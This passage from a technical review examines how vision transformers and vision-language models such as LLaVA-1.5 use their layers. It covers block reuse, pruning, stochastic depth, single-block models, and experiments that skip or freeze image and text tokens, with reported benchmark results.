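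Choosing the boundaries with the algorithm seems to help somewhat. Jacobs and colleagues made surrogates of a ViT-Base fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and compared the algorithm's partitions with ten random ones. The algorithm's choice was often more than one standard deviation above the random average. With two phases, however, there are only eleven possible boundaries, so ten different alternatives would cover all the others, and one or two of them could have done as well as the algorithm's choice.

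*Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses phases to decide which layers to repeat in the image encoder of a vision-language model. It favors a stretch of layers within one phase, arguing that a longer stretch would mix different stages of processing, but it still tests several stretches before choosing one.

### One new block can replace a whole phase

If one new block can do a phase's work by running several times, a single run might also be enough. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, tested this by replacing each phase with one block that runs once. They started each new block as a copy of an original block or an average of the phase's blocks, whichever came closest to reproducing the phase's output, and then trained the new network to match the original. They tested the base versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and DeiT III, a later version of DeiT. In the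 table, every shortened model stores six blocks, and the last column shows a pruning method that doesn't use phases.

| Model | Intact, 12 blocks | Six blocks, reused as in Raptor | Six blocks, each run once | Pruned without phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 83.1% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| DINOv3 | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.1% |

Running each block once gives nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as repeating it, with about half the computation. Tomar and colleagues conclude that repetition is one convenient way to compress a phase but doesn't describe what the original blocks do. They argue that any run of blocks making small changes would produce the same square in the similarity matrix. Their classification results support this, but in segmentation, repeating blocks preserves more of the original performance. DINOv2's score fell from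 47.3% to 44.2% with repeated blocks and to 42.9% with blocks that run once. DINOv3's fell from 54.9% to 49.1% and 47.4%, respectively.

The pruning column also shows a limit to what the phases can explain, since using them improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 points over pruning without them. When Tomar and colleagues reduced the models to five blocks, the difference was at most 0.1 points. Retraining evidently allows a vision transformer to work with half its depth even when the cuts don't follow the phases.

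### Stochastic depth makes phases stronger

Jacobs and colleagues trained ViT-Base models from scratch on CIFAR-100 with different rates of stochastic depth. They dropped early and late blocks equally often, unlike the usual schedule. At higher rates, the outputs of different blocks became more similar, and surrogates with three blocks reproduced them more accurately. The researchers excluded the models with rates of 0.7 and above from the later comparisons because their training had gone wrong.

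Stochastic depth probably encourages phases because dropping a block feeds the next one an earlier output. Over many training steps, neighbouring blocks learn to work with each other's inputs, which favours blocks that make small changes and keep the residual stream in a common format. But stochastic depth isn't necessary for phases, since DINOv2-Base was distilled from a larger model without it and still has clear phases.

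A model that is easier to compress is not necessarily better. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Jacobs and colleagues found that the original models were most accurate at an intermediate rate of stochastic depth, while the surrogates kept matching them more closely as the rate rose. They also found that a surrogate could imitate an untrained vision transformer better than a trained one. Part of the fit therefore comes from the architecture, so a good fit alone doesn't show that training taught the network to repeat a computation. Training also affects the fit, which worsened when a model began to overfit its training images.

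### Comparing the dose with language models

Sun and colleagues found that replacing the middle layers of language models with copies of the centre layer was the most harmful change they tried. DINOv2-Base, however, tolerated replacements within a phase. Much of this difference could come from the number of layers replaced.

In the example of layers that each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, deleting m layers causes an error of length √m, and replacing them with copies of one other layer causes an error of length √(m + m²):

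| Layers affected | Error if deleted | Error if replaced with copies of one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |

The harm from copying grows faster with the number of blocks than the harm from deletion, because the copies all push the residual stream in the same direction. Jacobs and colleagues replaced at most three blocks, while Sun and colleagues replaced up to nearly the whole network. Copying the centre block across the middle of DINOv2-Base would also place copies of it on the other side of the boundary after block 7, so the replacement test results suggest that this model would collapse too.

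Garcia's measurements of single replacements show no consistent difference between vision and language models. In GPT-2-Medium, replacing a layer with its neighbour usually changed the predictions only slightly, but in Qwen3-8B none of the nearby pairs tested met the same threshold for a slight change. This difference between two language models is a reason not to treat DINOv2-Base as typical of vision transformers.

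A phase may still mean something different in vision transformers than in language models, since copying one layer across Llama 2's long middle phase fails. To test this, someone could replace blocks 2 to 7 of DINOv2-Base, which are all within one phase, with copies of block 4, and do the same with an equal share of the layers in a language model's middle phase.

The surrogates don't belong in this comparison because their blocks were trained to run repeatedly. *MeSH* (Yu et al., 2026) also trained language models to reuse their blocks. At 1.4 billion parameters, its model was about 1% more accurate on average than a larger one without reuse, and had a third fewer parameters outside the word embeddings.

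### Vision transformers with a single block

Two studies from 2026 trained vision transformers in which the same block runs at every depth. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, compared such a model, called bViT, with ordinary vision transformers trained by the same recipe. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, used a version of the DeiT III recipe. They also tested a block that stores several MLPs, called experts, and mixes their weights in different proportions at each depth. All the models in the table were trained on ImageNet without a teacher. The small and base versions run 12 blocks, and the large versions run 24.

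| Size | Byra: ordinary | Byra: one block | Bulat: ordinary | Bulat: one block | Bulat: one block, four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 68.1% | 79.9% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| Base | 78.9% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| Large | 80.8% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |

A single block isn't enough for a small model in any of the studies, but they differ on how much accuracy larger models lose. At base size, the loss is 1 point in Byra's comparison and 6.4 in Bulat's. Most of that difference comes from the ordinary models used for comparison. Byra and colleagues' training recipe, which left out stochastic depth, gave their ordinary base model a score almost 4 points lower than Bulat's, so that model may not have made full use of its separate blocks. Bulat's recipe comes from work on ordinary models and may suit a single block less well. When the best models of each kind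 are compared, the single-block model scores 4.9 points lower at base size and 3.6 points lower at large size.

Byra and colleagues also tested what limits the small model. Running its block 18 times instead of 12 hardly helped, nor did adding attention heads. Widening the model helped, as did using more distinct blocks while keeping the total at 12 runs. Accuracy rose from 68.1% with one block to 72.9% with two, 76.4% with four and 78.1% with six, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary model with 12 different blocks. A small vision transformer therefore seems to need only about six different blocks under this recipe.

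Bulat and colleagues give the best evidence on which parts need to vary with depth. Their model uses the same attention weights at every depth and varies only the MLP. Adding a second MLP expert raised the base model's accuracy from 76.4% to 81.9%, and with four experts it matched the ordinary model while storing 73% fewer weights. This suggests that, at base size, attention can share one set of weights across all depths, and that the single block is less accurate mostly because its MLP does not vary.

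A block that uses the same weights at every depth can still do different work at each step, because the tokens it receives have changed. In bViT-Base, the class token's attention settles on the main object about halfway through the steps, while accuracy rises sharply only after about six steps. Byra and colleagues also removed 60% of the directions along which the attention sublayer's value weights act. Accuracy was about 54% when each step kept the directions most important to it, but only 23% when every step kept the same ones.

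Bulat and colleagues also trained versions of their model to reproduce only the final output of DINOv2-Base, not its intermediate outputs. With eight experts, the model reached 83.9% on ImageNet, against 84.5% for the original, and 45.8% on segmentation, against 47.5%. In these versions, each expert that dominates does so over one continuous range of depths, much like the phases that Jacobs and colleagues found. This is partly because a small, smooth function of depth sets the proportions, so neighbouring steps tend to get similar mixtures. But the assignment of experts to depths also matters. Bulat and colleagues tried all 23 other ways of assigning four experts to the learned proportions, and every one made the model's final output less similar to DINOv2's.

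## Image tokens and text tokens in the same layers

Vision transformers and language models differ in size, training data and task, so it is hard to tell which of these explains why their depth profiles differ. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, remove some of these differences because image tokens and text tokens pass through the same blocks. Researchers can make only one kind of token skip a layer, then measure how much performance drops in the same model on the same question.

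Most of these studies use LLaVA-1.5, which has three parts. The encoder, a CLIP vision transformer with 24 blocks, turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patch tokens. The projector, a small MLP, converts each token to the width of the language model's residual stream. The language model, which has 32 layers in the 7B version, processes these image tokens together with the text of the question and writes an answer. Training first fits the projector alone, then the projector and the language model together, and leaves the encoder unchanged.

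Image tokens have already been through the encoder when they enter the first language layer, whereas text tokens enter it as vectors from a lookup table. The model produces its answer at the text positions, so the last layer's changes to the image tokens don't affect it. The same is true of patch tokens in a vision transformer.

### Putting back earlier representations

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. At a chosen layer, they replaced the image tokens' vectors with their vectors from an earlier layer, left the text tokens unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. They also did the reverse, replacing the text vectors with earlier ones. The test changes representations and leaves the blocks in place, but in effect one kind of token skips the layers between the two depths.

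Captions were scored by how similar in meaning they were to the intact model's. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, similarity stayed near its maximum of 1.0 after image substitutions, however far apart the two layers were, but fell steadily with distance after text substitutions. On questions about images, where the answer had to match the intact model's exactly, image substitutions again did little damage and text substitutions did more. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL showed the same pattern on both tasks.

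The flat curve for images is weaker evidence than it appears. In a 32-layer model, a gap of 24 layers is possible only if the substitution happens at layer 24 or later. By then, few layers remain to use the image tokens, and the text tokens have already received information from the original image tokens. Substituting text tokens is a more severe change, because it also erases any information they received from the image between the two depths.

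Ghosh and colleagues also removed the image tokens completely after a chosen layer. This did the least harm to multiple-choice answers of a single token, and more harm to answers that had to give both the option's letter and its text. Captions were very sensitive to early removal, and approached their original quality only when the image tokens stayed until the later layers. A caption has many words, and the model can use the image again for each one.

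Image tokens can therefore remain useful in layers where updating them further doesn't help. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) tests this by freezing the image tokens after layer 24 while the text tokens still attend to them. Performance fell only slightly on four benchmarks in two models, even though image tokens normally still change a lot in those layers.

### Freezing image tokens or text tokens

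Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *ShortV*. They froze either the image tokens or the text tokens in 19 of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A frozen token's vector passes through the layer unchanged, but other tokens can still attend to it. For each kind of token, they chose the 19 layers where freezing those tokens in that layer alone changed the output least, measured by KL divergence.

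| Frozen in 19 layers | GQA | MMBench | SEED-Bench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 36.3 |
| Image tokens | 60.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| Text tokens | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.9 | 23.7 |

In the single-layer measurements, the first and last layers contributed most for text tokens, as in text-only language models. For image tokens, the first layers and the late ones contributed least, and the layers between them contributed most. Even in those middle layers, freezing the image tokens changed the output less than freezing the text tokens in the same layer.

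Part of the gap in the table arises because the text tokens include the last position, which supplies the output as a class token does. Freezing it stops it from collecting information for 19 layers. A fairer test would freeze only the earlier words of the question. If the model then tolerated freezing text nearly as well as freezing images, the gap would be due to freezing the output position rather than to the kind of content.

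### Where skipping starts to hurt

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, used a harsher intervention in which image tokens skipped a range of layers and text tokens couldn't attend to them anywhere in that range. The skipped range either started at the input and grew, or was a window of five layers that moved through the network.

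They averaged the results over six benchmarks, with 2,000 examples from each: GQA and VQAv2, which contain open questions about photographs, and the multiple-choice tests MME, SEED-Bench and MMBench, the last in both English and Chinese. They rescaled performance so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with no access to the image. This matters because part of the answer can often be guessed from the question alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9% on GQA with the image and 39.1% without it, so a rescaled score of 0.9 corresponds to about 59.6%.

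All the models kept more than 90% of their performance when image tokens skipped the first six layers. Performance fell to the level of a model given no image only when image tokens skipped about half the network. The most harmful windows of layers were around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 of 36 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Windows at the very beginning or end had no effect.

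By contrast, when the same kind of model answered text-only questions, skipping just a few early layers brought its performance on six language benchmarks close to guessing. A small window of layers could be skipped without much harm only in the second half of the network. Palacios and colleagues suggest that the early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, a step that is unnecessary for image tokens.

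Skipping a window of layers for the image tokens could do harm because the image tokens need processing there, or because the text tokens need to collect information from them there. To separate the two, Palacios and colleagues also ran the image tokens through every layer and blocked only the attention from text to image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two interventions began to do harm at similar depths. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, blocking attention up to somewhere between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but skipping the same layers did a lot of harm. Those layers evidently prepare the image tokens before the text tokens use them.

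### Conditions for skipping safely

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, set out when image tokens can safely enter the language model late or leave it early. Late entry is safe if the image tokens barely change in the skipped layers and the text tokens barely depend on them there. Early exit is safe if the text pays little attention to the image in the remaining layers. For image tokens that enter at layer L, they prove the bound

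‖intact output − altered output‖ ≤ μ [(L − 1)ε + δ(λᴸ − 1)/(λ − 1)]

Here ε is the most that the image tokens change from one layer to the next, and δ is the most that a layer's text output changes when the image is absent. The term λ is how much one layer can enlarge an existing difference in the text, and μ is how much all the layers after L can enlarge the total.

The bound grows quickly with depth. If ε and δ are both 0.1 and λ is 2, the expression in square brackets is 1.8 for L = 4 and 26.2 for L = 8. A λ of 2 is therefore enough to make the guarantee useless after several layers, yet Hartman and colleagues call their estimates of the amplification in LLaVA-1.5-7B small because they are all below 25. Skipping may still work when the bound is large, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

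The cosine distance between an image token's vectors in neighbouring layers measures how much the token changes. The table shows the share of image tokens for which this distance was below 0.05 at layer 4, followed by accuracy on general questions about images when the image tokens entered at a late layer.

| Model | Tokens that barely changed | No layers skipped | 4 skipped | 8 skipped | 12 skipped |
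|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.2% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 37.0% | 26.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.5% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 74.7% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 97.4% | 77.0% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92.5% | 82.3% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 52.6% |

Hartman and colleagues conclude that their conditions predict when skipping is safe. The two LLaVA-1.5 models support this, but Qwen2.5-VL lost almost 24 points after skipping four layers in which most of its image tokens seemed to change very little. On reasoning tasks, LLaVA-NeXT fell from 38.4% to 24.8%, although 96.1% of its tokens met the threshold. Cosine distance ignores changes in a vector's length, which the bound includes. It also ignores depth. Yuan and colleagues found that it makes the early layers look more redundant than they are, since a small early change can affect every later layer.

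Captioning holds up much better than question answering when image tokens enter the model at a later layer. When image tokens skipped the first eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, rose slightly, while its accuracy on general questions dropped by 19 points. This fits the removal test, in which captioning depended on the image in the later layers.

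### Has the encoder already done the work?

In all these experiments, image tokens pass through an entire vision transformer before they reach the first language layer, so their tolerance may only show that most of their processing is already finished.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that image tokens don't need the language model's early layers, because the projector already produces vectors suited to the middle layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens enter the language model with much longer vectors than text tokens, so what the early layers add hardly changes their direction. When the researchers shrank the image vectors to 1% of their length, the early layers actively transformed them, much as they do text, but the model understood images less well.

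They also retrained the model with image tokens entering at later layers. When the tokens entered at layer 8, the model's average on general benchmarks fell only from 58.7 to 57.9. Its score for locating described objects rose from 54.0 to 56.8 when they entered at layer 5. Hartman and colleagues found a much larger loss after skipping eight layers, but they did not retrain their model and used partly different benchmarks. Their larger loss therefore probably came mostly from the sudden change rather than from a need for those layers.

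Llama-3.2-Vision-90B never passes its image features through the ordinary language layers. Instead, additional attention layers give the text tokens direct access to the encoder's output. In tests by Palacios and colleagues, the model scored 81.4 on the English MMBench, about the same as InternVL2-8B's 81.7. The two models differ greatly in size, but the result shows that a language model can use image features without processing them further.

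Tasks that depend on position, however, still need the image tokens to exchange information after the encoder, inside the language model. When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B without attention updates to the image tokens, the general average stayed at 58.7, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Removing the MLP updates instead lowered that score only to 50.6. LLaVA-OneVision apparently also needs the image tokens to exchange information in its early layers.

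To measure what the encoder contributes, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained language models with 323 million parameters to read images through either a frozen, pretrained encoder or a single linear map from pixels. They then shuffled the patches within each image. On documents, shuffling raised the prediction loss by 0.70 nats in the model with an encoder but only by 0.06 in the one without. After shuffling, the two models had nearly equal losses on five of the six image types. The encoder's advantage therefore came mostly from information about how the patches are arranged, which a vision transformer has to compute in its own blocks.

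Larger models without an encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, do learn to use this arrangement. According to earlier work that Ge and colleagues cite, the shallow layers of such models take over the encoder's role. Skipping the first few layers for image tokens in these models would test the objection directly. If it did serious damage in Gemma 4 but not in LLaVA, LLaVA's tolerance would come from the encoder. The skipping studies described here tested only models with an encoder, and Palacios and colleagues leave models trained on both images and text from the start to future work.

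### What carries over to a vision transformer

An image token entering LLaVA's language model has already passed through a vision encoder, so it is more like a patch token arriving at a 25th block than one entering the first. Its tolerance in early language layers therefore doesn't predict how the early blocks of a vision transformer will behave. Those blocks receive raw patches, which makes them closer to language layers receiving raw words, and the first block is fragile in both cases.

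The late layers offer a better comparison. In both kinds of model, tokens that don't supply the output can stop changing near the end with little loss, consistent with how patch tokens settle in vision transformers. But deleting a late block from a vision transformer also removes the class token's update, whereas in the vision-language experiments the text tokens still pass through every layer, so those experiments are more like skipping a block for the patch tokens alone.

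The sensitive middle layers, where text tokens collect information from the image, have no clear counterpart in a vision transformer, which has no text tokens. Its class token does collect information from the patches, but in the models studied so far it changes most in the late blocks.

Even so, these experiments show that a layer's weights and position alone can't explain the depth profile. LLaVA's first language layer applies the same weights to every token, yet skipping it matters far more for text tokens than for image tokens. The effect of skipping a layer also depends on how much processing the tokens have already had and on whether the model reads its output from them.
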